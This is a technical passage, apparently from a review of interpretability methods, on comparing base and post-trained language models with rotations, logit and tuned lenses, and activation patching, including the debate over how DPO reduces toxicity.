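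Language models make the choice harder. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero vector in place of each token's vector. They concede that no real text produces it, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. *FRInGe* (2026) lists a series of newer proposals, so researchers have not settled on a standard. A person would notice a cat in the explanation of a handwritten digit, but probably not a comparable distortion in the scores of a thousand activations. (Attribution patching needs a reference activation for the same reason.)

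### Two checkpoints with different coordinates

A transformer's internal states have no fixed encoding either. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing what the model does. They used this to compress models, rotating the stream so that the least important directions lined up with individual coordinates and then removing those coordinates.

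Let Q be a rotation, or any other matrix with QᵀQ = I, and replace every residual state h with Qh. A matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WQᵀ, so it still computes WQᵀQh = Wh. A matrix V that writes to the stream becomes QV, so its output is rotated too. Between these steps, the model divides the state by its length, which a rotation preserves. Some models also subtract the average or rescale each coordinate, and these operations must first be folded into the neighbouring matrices. *ARO* (2026) notes that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation.

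The unembedding matrix U also reads from the stream, so the logit lens gives the same output as before: UQᵀQh = Uh.

Suppose a stream has two coordinates and its state is (4, 3). If the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no", the logits are 4 and 3. A quarter turn of both the state and the vectors changes the state to (−3, 4) and the vectors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the logits are still 4 and 3. The cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0, whereas it would be 1 if they pointed the same way. A researcher comparing checkpoints would normally conclude that training had completely changed the state. Decoding the new state with the old unembedding gives −3 and 4, so the lens would now rank "no" above "yes".

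| Quantity | After rotating one of two identical checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Same |
| Logit lens with the checkpoint's own unembedding | Same |
| Attention patterns and MLP neuron activations | Same |
| Cosine similarity between two states in one checkpoint | Same |
| Cosine similarity between the checkpoints' states | Different |
| Tuned lens or feature dictionary trained on the other checkpoint | Wrong readings |
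| Which residual coordinates rank as most important | Different |

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, relabelled the residual coordinates of real models by reordering them and, where the architecture allowed it, flipping their signs. Across seven architectures, the logits moved by about 0.0001 at most. In four language models, the ten coordinates with the highest gradient-times-activation scores had no overlap with the original ten, and undoing the relabelling restored all of them. Sweeney also moved an adapter, a small set of trained weight changes, into a relabelled copy of the model it came from. Its accuracy at classifying film reviews fell from 94.5% to 62.2%, and returned to 94.4% once Sweeney relabelled the adapter too. MLP neurons keep their activations under these changes, but the neurons within a layer can also be reordered without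 changing the model's behaviour, so explanations that identify neurons by number have the same problem.

### Why fine-tuned models usually keep their base's coordinates

Fine-tuning starts from the base checkpoint's weights and changes them in small steps. A compensated rotation doesn't change the training loss, so the gradient never pushes the weights towards such a rotation. Some drift is still possible, because common optimizers don't follow the gradient exactly.

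Sweeney's measurements fit this expectation. He paired each coordinate in one checkpoint with the coordinate in the other whose activations matched it best. Between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, every coordinate matched itself in the model pairs he tested. Between a base model and a version trained further on mathematics, 96.2% did. Between two models from separate pretraining runs, Qwen2-1.5B and a descendant of Qwen2.5, 0.2% did.

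But such matching can miss a moderate rotation. If two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance rotate into each other by 30 degrees, each still correlates at 0.87 with its original version and at only 0.5 with the other's, so both count as unchanged.

Tests of whether tools transfer are more direct, and their results vary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) collects several. For Mistral-7B, researchers replaced a chat model's activations with reconstructions from a feature dictionary. A dictionary trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's prediction performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. For the first version of Gemma 2B, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

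Transfer can also depend on the layer and the text. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested dictionaries on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, and found that those trained on the base version worked on the instruction-tuned version at five of the six depths tested, but not at the deepest. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations at matching depths on web text, while their later layers diverged on instructions. A check on web text would therefore have missed the divergence on exactly the prompts that instruction tuning targets. (Prompt format can itself cause differences between checkpoints.)

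Some studies assume shared coordinates without saying so. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applied existing dictionaries to fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model. It argues that because the dictionaries stayed fixed, any change in their output "reflects a genuine representational shift". But a compensated rotation would also change their output, with no effect on behaviour. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the base model's dictionary on every checkpoint "to ensure a consistent latent space", but a shared dictionary can't make the checkpoints' coordinates consistent. Both studies compare models with a common ancestor, so the assumption is probably close to true. A crosscoder like the one in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) depends on it less, because it learns separate directions for each model.

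One way to test the assumption is to fit a rotation between the checkpoints on some of the text, undo it, and see whether the base model's tool works better on the rest. When Sweeney did this for the base and mathematics models, the dictionary's normalized reconstruction error rose from 0.673 to 1.115, where 0 is perfect, so a simple rotation doesn't seem to explain why the dictionary transferred badly. A lower error alone wouldn't have proved that the difference was harmless, because training can rotate a state without adjusting the weights that take it as input, which changes what the model computes.

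Researchers can test an analysis by rotating the activation space of a copy of the base checkpoint, adjusting the weights so that the outputs stay the same, and comparing the copy with the original. Any difference they find beyond rounding error is an artefact of the coordinates. A method that fails this test can still be useful for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, if the researchers have checked that the two share coordinates at the layer and on the prompts they are studying.

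## Reading predictions from middle layers before and after training

Researchers often use the logit lens or the tuned lens to show where post-training changed a model, plotting the next-token predictions decoded from the hidden state at each layer. But these predictions depend on the hidden state and the decoder, and training can change both.

### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). For the state h at layer ℓ,

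LogitLens(h) = U · norm(h),

where norm is the model's final normalization, which rescales the state, and U is the unembedding matrix. The model's actual final state is h plus whatever the later layers add, so using the lens amounts to setting all those later additions to zero.

In GPT-2, the readings from early layers were often nonsense or rough guesses, and they gradually got closer to the final output in later layers. After "model with 175", for example, the lens showed "million" before the final output, a comma. The post suggests that the lens works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, which tends to keep the coordinates the same, and because a common training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason is a guarantee, and the post points out that a model could compute exactly the same thing while rotating its state at every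 layer, which would make the lens fail.

The logit lens fails on some real models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) could not use it to get plausible predictions from most layers of GPT-Neo, BLOOM or the smallest OPT model. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the OPT model, the top prediction was often the token the model had just received.

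They also measured a bias. If the lens were unbiased, each vocabulary token would get the same average probability from a middle layer as from the final layer, over a large sample of text. They compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q),

which is zero when the distributions p and q are equal. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits. That is like giving the tokens the model actually favours a probability 16 to 32 times too low, on a geometric average. The corresponding figure for the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times larger than the other, was 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues conclude that a logit lens curve doesn't show a belief being updated on evidence, because a rational belief would not drift in a predictable direction.

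### The tuned lens

Zero is an arbitrary stand-in for what the later layers add. If those additions are far from zero on average, the model may rely on the average. The representation also drifts with depth, so a state from layer 6 may not be in the form that the unembedding expects. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for both with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer, together called a translator:

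TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only A and b to minimize the average of KL(p_final ‖ p_lens), the divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens reading, over ordinary text. The translators start as the identity, so the tuned lens initially equals the logit lens, and they train for 250 steps. After training, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better on every model tested.

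The translator's training target can lead it to hide intermediate results. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" by working out "Texas" in its middle layers and "Austin" later. Training rewards the translator for matching the model's final output, so it isn't rewarded for showing "Texas". If hidden states that contain "Texas" tend to precede the output "Austin", the translator can learn to display "Austin" at a layer where the model has not yet computed it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) avoids the tuned lens for this reason when looking for intermediate results, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) recounts the same objection.

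Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a recent alternative, replaces the translator with the average derivative of the final state with respect to the middle state, so it estimates how a small change in the middle state would affect the output. Its advantage may not hold for all models. A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. However, GPT-2 is the model on which the logit lens first worked well.

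### Decodable information and used information

A token is decodable from a state if some decoder can recover it, but the model uses that information only if later layers or the output step depend on it. A lens measures decodability. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) calls this "representational rather than causal evidence" and therefore pairs its lens readings with interventions.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions in the state that most affect their tuned lens's reading also affect the model's output. They replaced the state's value along each direction with its average and measured how much the model's final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the output. In another test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced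 the values along the ten most influential directions with values from a different text. The lens reading and the output tended to shift in similar ways. The similarity was greater in later layers, and somewhat greater for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

This is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on parts of the state that matter to the model, but weaker evidence about any particular reading. A direction along which states vary a lot will probably affect both the lens and the model, and a high correlation over many directions doesn't show that "Austin" at layer 12 helped produce "Austin" at the end.

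*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives a clear case of information that can be decoded from a model but that the model apparently doesn't use. Billa trained a simple classifier to recognize, from the state of Gemma-2-2B, which prompts had a given answer, and it was more than 93% accurate at every layer. Billa then steered the model by taking the average difference between its states on prompts with and without that answer, and adding it to the model's state on other prompts. In early layers this had no effect on the answer. For prompts that continue a sequence, such as days of the week, steering at the layer where the classifier did best raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

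Billa attributes the classifier's success to spare capacity, since a state with 2,304 dimensions has room to separate almost any two groups. But the accuracy was cross-validated, and spare capacity alone doesn't help a classifier on prompts it has not seen. The state probably contained the information, in a form that adding the vector could not turn into an answer.

A model can also use information that the logit lens does not show. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", yet the word ranked low in the lens until the last few layers. The model must have carried the word forward in some other form. A flat lens curve is therefore weak evidence that training did not change a layer.

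### How reliable the readings are

The two lenses can give sharply different results for which layer matters. Billa used each lens to choose a layer for steering, picking the layer where the lens most often ranked the correct answer first, and compared the effect of steering there with the effect at the best of all 26 layers. The last column of the table shows a rule that needs no lens.

| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Always the second-to-last layer |
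|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% | 92% |
| Sequence | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Opposites, plurals and tenses | 99.7% | 88% | 99.6% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% | 79% |

The logit lens missed only on geography, and excluding the final layer, as Billa does elsewhere, removes that miss. Billa argues that the logit lens does well here because steering adds a vector that the model's own output step must decode, and the logit lens applies that same step. The tuned lens is better at showing when information first appears. This makes sense, but the table is weak evidence that a lens can locate anything more precisely than "late", because the fixed rule does almost as well. Two of the steering vectors are also based on only three or four prompts with the target answer.

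Lens findings from one model family may not carry over to another. DoLa, a method for making answers more factual, is based on the idea that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers. It compares the final distribution with a logit lens reading from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for the first Llama model and from 23% to 26% for Pythia. It stayed the same or fell for the other eight, dropping from 44% to 39% for the largest Qwen 2 model.

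Da Silva and colleagues then plotted the lens readings. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then jumped at the same layer, so the earlier layers provided little useful contrast. DoLa's failure shows that a plausible explanation of the readings, developed on one model family, did not hold for most others, though it doesn't show that the readings were wrong. This is a good reason to test an explanation of post-training on more than one pair of checkpoints.

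### When the decoder changes

Suppose a middle-layer state is h = (1, 0.8). The output vector for token A, which opens a curt reply, is (1, 0), and the one for token B, which opens a polite reply, is (0, 1). The lens gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.8, so A leads by 0.2. Post-training then shrinks A's vector to (0.7, 0) and leaves h exactly as it was. A now scores 0.7 and B still scores 0.8, so the lead changes from +0.2 to −0.1. (The final normalization would divide both scores by the same number, so it can't undo the flip.)

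Training changed the output matrix, and the final output may well be more polite. The middle layers and those before them still compute what they did before training, but an engineer who compares the two lens curves would wrongly conclude that the middle layers had learned to prefer politeness.

The same two readings could come from a real change in the state. If the output vectors stay fixed and h moves to (0.7, 0.8), the lead also goes from +0.2 to −0.1. Researchers can tell these cases apart by decoding each checkpoint's state with both checkpoints' decoders, on the same tokens. Each decoder consists of the final normalization and the unembedding, plus the translator if there is one.

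| | Base decoder | Post-trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| **Base state** | +0.2 in both cases | −0.1 if A's vector shrank; +0.2 if the state moved |
| **Post-trained state** | +0.2 if A's vector shrank; −0.1 if the state moved | −0.1 in both cases |

Each cell supports a different conclusion:

- **Base state, base decoder:** which tokens the state favours in the base checkpoint. This is the starting point for the comparisons.
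- **Post-trained state, post-trained decoder:** the same for the post-trained checkpoint. A difference from the starting point shows that the reading changed, but not where.
- **Post-trained state, base decoder:** a difference from the starting point shows that the state changed in a way the base decoder can read. This requires the checkpoints to share coordinates.
- **Base state, post-trained decoder:** a difference from the starting point shows that the new decoder alone can shift the reading. If it accounts for the whole shift, the curves are no evidence of a change in the middle layers.

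Training often changes both the state and the decoder. If h moves to (0.7, 0.8) and A's vector also shrinks to (0.7, 0), the lead falls to 0.49 − 0.8 = −0.31. The change in the state contributes 0.30 to that fall when measured with the base decoder, but 0.21 with the post-trained one. Neither figure is more correct, so a study should report both.

Some designs hold the decoder fixed without drawing up the table. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) subtracts one model's activations from the other's and decodes the difference, always with the fine-tuned model's unembedding. Apart from the effects of normalization, any token that stands out must then come from a difference in the activations.

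#### Retraining the lens

With a tuned lens, the translator can also differ between the two models. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used tuned lenses to measure whether models settle later on answers that turn out wrong. On a set of science questions, the correlation was 0.480 for Llama-3-8B and 0.213 for its instruction-tuned version. Training may have weakened the link, or the gap may come from differences between the translators fitted to the two models. Kim and colleagues draw no conclusion about training from these numbers, which would not be enough on their own to support one.

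One remedy is to use the base model's translator for both models. Belrose and colleagues tried this by applying LLaMA 13B's translator, with Vicuna's unembedding, to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On conversations, this lens matched Vicuna's final output about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna, but on web text it was up to 0.3 bits per byte worse. They conclude that fine-tuning hardly affects the representations that the lens uses.

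That result covers one pair of models. At about four bytes per token, an error of 0.3 bits per byte is more than one bit per token, which is enough to hide or imitate many training effects. The good result on conversations is also less reassuring because both lenses were trained on web text, so the Vicuna lens had no special advantage on conversations.

It is safer to fit a lens to each checkpoint, using the same text and settings, and apply both lenses to the hidden states of both checkpoints. *Silent Dissent* (2026) does part of this. The available Jacobian lens for its Gemma model had been fitted to the base version, so the study fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned version and kept the base lens for a second reading. A result that appears with only one lens may be an artifact of that lens.

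#### Randomizing the weights

A randomization test shows how much of a curve the decoder can produce without anything the layers under study have learned. The researcher replaces the weights of all layers up to the one being read with random numbers, fits a new translator to the original model's final distribution, and plots the curve again. The residual stream still carries the current token's embedding past the random layers, so the translator can learn that "York" often follows "New". Any predictions the decoder can still make in this run are not evidence of what those layers had learned.

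The logit lens has no parameters to fit, so the same run mainly shows the bias built into the output matrix. Repeating the run with each checkpoint's decoder would show whether training changed that bias.

#### Intervening on the direction read

The table shows where the reading changes, but the model may not use the underlying change in the state. Testing whether it does requires altering the state along the direction that the lens reads. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) write this direction as the difference between two output vectors, v = u_A − u_B. The normalizing constant in softmax cancels, so the log-odds of A against B are norm(h) · v. In the example, v is (1, −1).

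The researcher moves the base state along v by the amount that separates the two checkpoints, runs the remaining layers, and measures the final output. This is activation patching restricted to one direction. If the output moves towards that of the post-trained checkpoint, the model uses what the lens reads. If it hardly moves, the lens can decode a difference that does not explain the behaviour. The formula also shows that the lens misses any change in the normalized state at right angles to v, however large.

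### Two claims about post-training

Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, used both lenses to compare six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Zhou measured KL(p_ℓ ‖ p_final), the divergence between the prediction read from layer ℓ and the same model's final distribution. The instruction-tuned models stayed farther from their final predictions until later layers. A difference in final confidence alone could cause this, so Zhou matched tokens on the final distribution's confidence, its entropy and the margin between its top two tokens. A gap of 0.425 nats remained with the logit lens and 0.762 with the tuned lens (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The gap was therefore about 80% larger with the tuned lens, but it had the same sign with both.

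These results fill only the two cells in which each checkpoint's states are read with its own decoder, so they don't show that the middle layers changed. The divergence can also change because the final distribution has changed. Suppose a middle layer gives 60% to A and 40% to B in both checkpoints, but the base model ends at 90% for A and the post-trained model at 90% for B. Their final confidence, entropy and margin are identical, so matching on those keeps the pair. The divergence between the middle and final distributions is 0.31 nats in the base model and 0.75 in the post-trained one, and the later layers cause all of the difference.

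This fits Zhou's conclusion that, of the parts tested, the late MLPs influence the gap most. Putting the instruction-tuned late MLPs into the base models raised the gap by about 0.33 nats, while random changes of matched size raised it by 0.003. But the outcome is again a lens reading, so the experiment explains the gap but not the model's behaviour.

The input matters more. In the main comparison, the instruction-tuned models received their usual chat template and the base models received plain text. Zhou checked this in four model pairs by feeding both versions the same continuation. Without a template for either model, and with their final distributions matched, the logit lens gap was 0.202 nats on text written by the instruction-tuned model and 0.012 nats (interval −0.040 to 0.064) on text written by the base model. Zhou gives the second result less weight because the distributions were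 matched less closely there. Without matching, the gap on the base model's text was 0.429 nats.

Zhou argues that the template is part of the product because developers train and release these models with it. That is a fair argument about how released models run, but to test a claim about what training did to the weights, researchers should give both checkpoints identical tokens. With identical tokens, the effect is smaller and seems to depend on who wrote the text.

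The missing cells may matter little for these models. In *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026), Zhou joined the early layers of one checkpoint to the late layers of the other in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Four of these pairs also appear in the first study. Switching from the base to the instruction-tuned late layers favoured the instruction-tuned model's preferred token by 0.759 logits when the early layers came from the base model and by 2.439 when they came from the instruction-tuned model, a difference of 1.680. These figures use the instruction-tuned decoder. The difference was 1.704 with the base decoder, so the output matrices seem nearly interchangeable, at least for states that have passed through all the layers.

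*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that post-training makes MLPs write refusal more strongly into the residual stream, and that this writing becomes concentrated in late layers. The main comparison again used the chat template only for the instruction-tuned models. When the researchers repeated the comparison with the same plain-text cue for all models, measured at the same position, the writing was still stronger after training in all six model pairs. Its distribution across layers depended more on the context of the response, so the evidence that it becomes concentrated in late layers is weaker.

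## Testing mechanisms by swapping activations between models

A lens can show that two checkpoints differ internally, but not that the difference affects their behaviour. Activation patching can test whether an internal change made by training produced the change in behaviour, if the replacement activation comes from the other checkpoint.

### Activation patching and path patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching within one model as three runs:

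1. **Clean run:** the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. **Patched run:** the model reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes as usual.

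If the patched run moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that matters for the answer. The usual measure is the logit difference, LD, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run, the effect is 2/8, or 25%.

This effect includes every route from the component to the output. Path patching isolates the connection between two components, a sender and a receiver:

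1. Run the model on an original prompt and an altered one, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the altered prompt. Freeze the other attention heads at their original values, so that the change can't travel through them, and save the input that reaches the receiver. (Some versions freeze the MLPs too.)
3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved one. Let everything after the receiver compute as usual, and measure the output.

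Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used path patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to find out how LLaMA-7B keeps track of objects. Each prompt described seven objects in seven lettered boxes and ended with an incomplete sentence about one box, such as "Box F contains the". The altered prompts used for patching had random objects and labels. Each path's score was the relative change in the probability of the correct object, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scored −0.5.

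They began with the heads that most directly affected the output, then worked backwards to the heads that most affected those, and so on. Pruning left 72 heads in four groups. The "value fetcher" heads at the end of the chain attend to the correct object and copy it, and the "position transmitter" heads supply the information about where to attend. With all heads outside these groups replaced by their average outputs, the model still answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the intact model.

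### Patching between checkpoints

Two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82% of the box questions correctly. To find out why, Prakash and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model and the base model the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of selected heads in the base model with those from the same heads in the fine-tuned model. The base model takes the place of the corrupted run. The same swap works between two post-trained checkpoints, such as one trained with DPO and one with reinforcement learning.

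The result of such a swap can be expressed as a share of the change:

share = (base score − patched score) / (base score − post-trained score).

A share of 0% means the patch didn't change the score, and 100% means the patched base model scores the same as the post-trained one. The share is negative if the patch moves the score away from the post-trained model's, and above 100% if it overshoots. When the two checkpoints score almost the same, the denominator is close to zero and the share means little.

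Inserting the value fetchers' outputs from the fine-tuned models into the base model raised its accuracy from 0.66 to 0.82, matching the fine-tuned models. Inserting the position transmitters' outputs also helped substantially. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved a mechanism that the base model already had.

But this doesn't show that training changed the value fetchers. Their output is close to the final answer and reflects every change upstream. If training had improved only the position transmitters, the value fetchers would attend to the right object more often, and copying their outputs would still give a share of 100%. One way to separate the two explanations is to give the base model's value fetchers the inputs from the fine-tuned model without changing their weights. If accuracy rises just as much, the improvement came from upstream.

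### Inserting a change and removing it

The box experiment inserts a change into the base model. The reverse experiment puts base activations into the post-trained model and measures how much of the change disappears:

share removed = (patched score − post-trained score) / (base score − post-trained score).

In the customer-service example, where forcing the twelve neurons back cost 45 of the 50 points gained, the share removed is 90%.

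The two experiments can give opposite results. Suppose training changes two parts of a model, X and Y, and the model goes from never refusing harmful requests to always refusing them.

| How the changes work | Insert X's change into the base model | Remove X's change from the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal needs both changes | 0% | 100% |
| Either change is enough | 100% | 0% |

Patching Y gives the same results. A study that only inserted changes would miss the role of both parts in the first case, and a study that only removed them would miss it in the second. The two parts' shares add up to 0% or 200%, so a share of 24% for one component doesn't mean that the other 76% comes from the rest of the model. Patching X and Y together, as well as separately, would reveal the interaction.

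Interactions like this occur in real models. Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at once and compared the effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. Zhou's layer swaps between checkpoints showed a similar interaction between early and late layers.

### How DPO makes a model less toxic

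The best-known dispute over a post-training mechanism concerns toxicity. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognize toxic comments from the last-layer state of GPT-2 Medium. They looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors point in the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promote swear words and insults, and subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

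DPO lowered the score to 0.208 while hardly changing the weights. The toxic neurons kept their output vectors but became less active. Lee and colleagues explained this as a bypass, in which many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the states that activate these neurons. The neurons are still there, which would explain why such training is easy to undo.

To test the explanation, they took the seven neurons most aligned with the probe and multiplied their input vectors, which determine when a neuron fires, by ten. The DPO model's toxicity rose to 0.458, about the same as before training. This shows that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO made the model less toxic by lowering their activity. Similarly, turning up the radiator can warm a room that cooled because someone opened a window. A tenfold increase may also push the neurons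 well past their original activity, so a better test would restore exactly that activity.

The training data may also have favoured this explanation. Each preference pair contained an ordinary GPT-2 continuation and a toxic one generated by steering GPT-2 with the same probe the researchers used to find the neurons. Training against the steered text with DPO could make neurons aligned with the probe more important than they would be with human-written examples.

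#### How much the toxic neurons account for

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured the neurons' contribution in four models, using the same kind of preference pairs. (Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, is a co-author.) They selected the 256 neurons most aligned with each model's probe and set their activations in the base model to their average values after DPO. For GPT-2, toxicity fell from 0.545 to 0.465, compared with 0.210 for full DPO. The share is

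(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 = 24%.

The base score differs from the earlier study's because the two studies used different toxicity classifiers. The table also includes the later study's alternative explanation, in which four much larger groups of neurons together reduce toxicity.

| Model | Base | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share | Four groups patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
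| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% | 0.138 | 117% |

Yang and colleagues fairly conclude that the original explanation is incomplete, but they also describe it as attributing DPO's effect "solely" to dampened toxic neurons, which omits part of that explanation. The original study said that the weight changes were spread across the network and that they affected the output through a few neurons.

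The low shares don't prove that the neurons are unimportant, because the patch only inserts their change into the base model. If lower activity in these neurons reduces toxicity only after other parts of the model have changed, inserting it alone would have little effect, but removing it from the DPO model could restore much of the toxicity. Putting the base model's activations for the 256 neurons into the DPO model would test this.

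The patch also holds each patched neuron's activation constant, when it would normally vary from word to word. A neuron that fires strongly just before a swear word can no longer do so, regardless of how DPO changed its average. This flattening could account for some of the 24%, and setting the same neurons to their pre-DPO averages would show how much.

#### The four groups

The alternative explanation groups neurons by whether their output vector points towards or away from toxicity, as defined by the probe, and by whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. It includes only neurons whose contribution in the toxic direction fell during DPO, which made up 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, depending on the model.

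Much of the pattern follows from these definitions. Two yes-or-no criteria sort neurons into four groups in any model. Since DPO hardly changed the output vectors, a toxic-pointing neuron's contribution could fall only if its activation fell, and an opposite-pointing neuron's contribution could fall only if its activation rose. The direction in which each group's activations moved is therefore not a separate finding.

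The selection also explains how a patch can reduce toxicity more than DPO does. Suppose DPO changes four neurons' contributions to toxicity by −5, −4, +3 and +2, for a net change of −4. Patching only the first two gives −9, or 225% of DPO's net change. Yang and colleagues explain the overshoot similarly, since their patch leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted toward toxicity. When they patched those neurons instead, GPT-2's toxicity rose from 0.545 to 0.853.

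These experiments are good evidence that the probe's direction affects toxicity, and that changes in MLP activations can reduce toxicity as much as DPO does. They don't identify which neurons reduced toxicity in the DPO model. According to an appendix, the activation shifts had almost no correlation with how toxic a neuron was and were "largely random". If so, random shifts of the same size, sorted in the same way, might also lower toxicity. Testing this, and patching all MLP neurons without selection, would show how much the four groups explain.

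The patched models also differ from the DPO models in F1, which measures how closely a model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence matches the real one. GPT-2's F1 was 0.193 before DPO and 0.195 after it, but 0.170 with the four groups patched. Patching also lowered F1 in the other three models. The patch reproduces the toxicity score but makes the text somewhat worse, while DPO had almost no such effect.

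Yang and colleagues also lowered toxicity without using any activations from the DPO model. They changed about 55% of the neurons' activations by 1% each, in whichever direction lowers toxicity, and GPT-2's toxicity score fell to 0.203. They present this as validating their understanding of DPO. But subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer lowered the score to 0.310, which would count as 70% of DPO's effect. Many interventions can make a model less toxic, so matching DPO's score is weak evidence that an intervention works the way DPO does.

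### How the choice of prompt, metric and ablation affects the result

Much of the evidence about how reliable patching is comes from one task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work traced a circuit for this task, including three "name mover" attention heads that copy the correct name to the output.

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of corrupted prompt affected which heads patching detected. When they changed the second "John", patching detected at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of patching detected all three. Different corruptions remove different information, and patching shows where the model uses what was removed.

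Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. In GPT-2 XL, the middle MLP layers looked two to five times as important for recalling facts when the subject was corrupted with noise as when it was replaced with a similar one. Noise can also put the model in an unusual state. On normal prompts, the name mover heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention, but with noise they gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with similar ones where possible.

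The choice of metric also affects which heads are found. Two other heads in the circuit make the right answer less likely, but measuring probability revealed only one. The corrupted prompt had already reduced the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so it had little room to fall further. The logit difference has no lower limit, and it revealed both heads.

Patching between checkpoints can avoid the need for a corrupted prompt, but it can still miss an effect when the measured behavior is already rare. If a base model refuses 1% of harmful requests, a patch that makes refusal less likely can lower the refusal rate by at most one percentage point. The results can also depend on the choice of prompts. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, advise using several sets of prompts and tracking how much the outcome varies between them.

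Scores for whole circuits have similar problems. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling the rest of the model and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in this test, including whether to replace a component's whole output or only particular connections, and whether the replacement is zero, an average or a value from another prompt. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of these choices.

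Two tests that both seem to measure whether a circuit is sufficient can differ in which routes to the output they leave open. In one, the researcher runs a corrupted prompt and inserts clean activations into the circuit. The clean information can then reach the output through connections outside the circuit. In the other, the researcher runs a clean prompt and corrupts every connection outside the circuit, which closes those routes. Miller and colleagues found that small changes in method often led to significantly different scores, and they conclude that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. For example, the perfect score for LLaMA's 72 box-tracking heads was measured with the other heads replaced by their averages, and another replacement might have given a different score.

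### Directions that work only when patched

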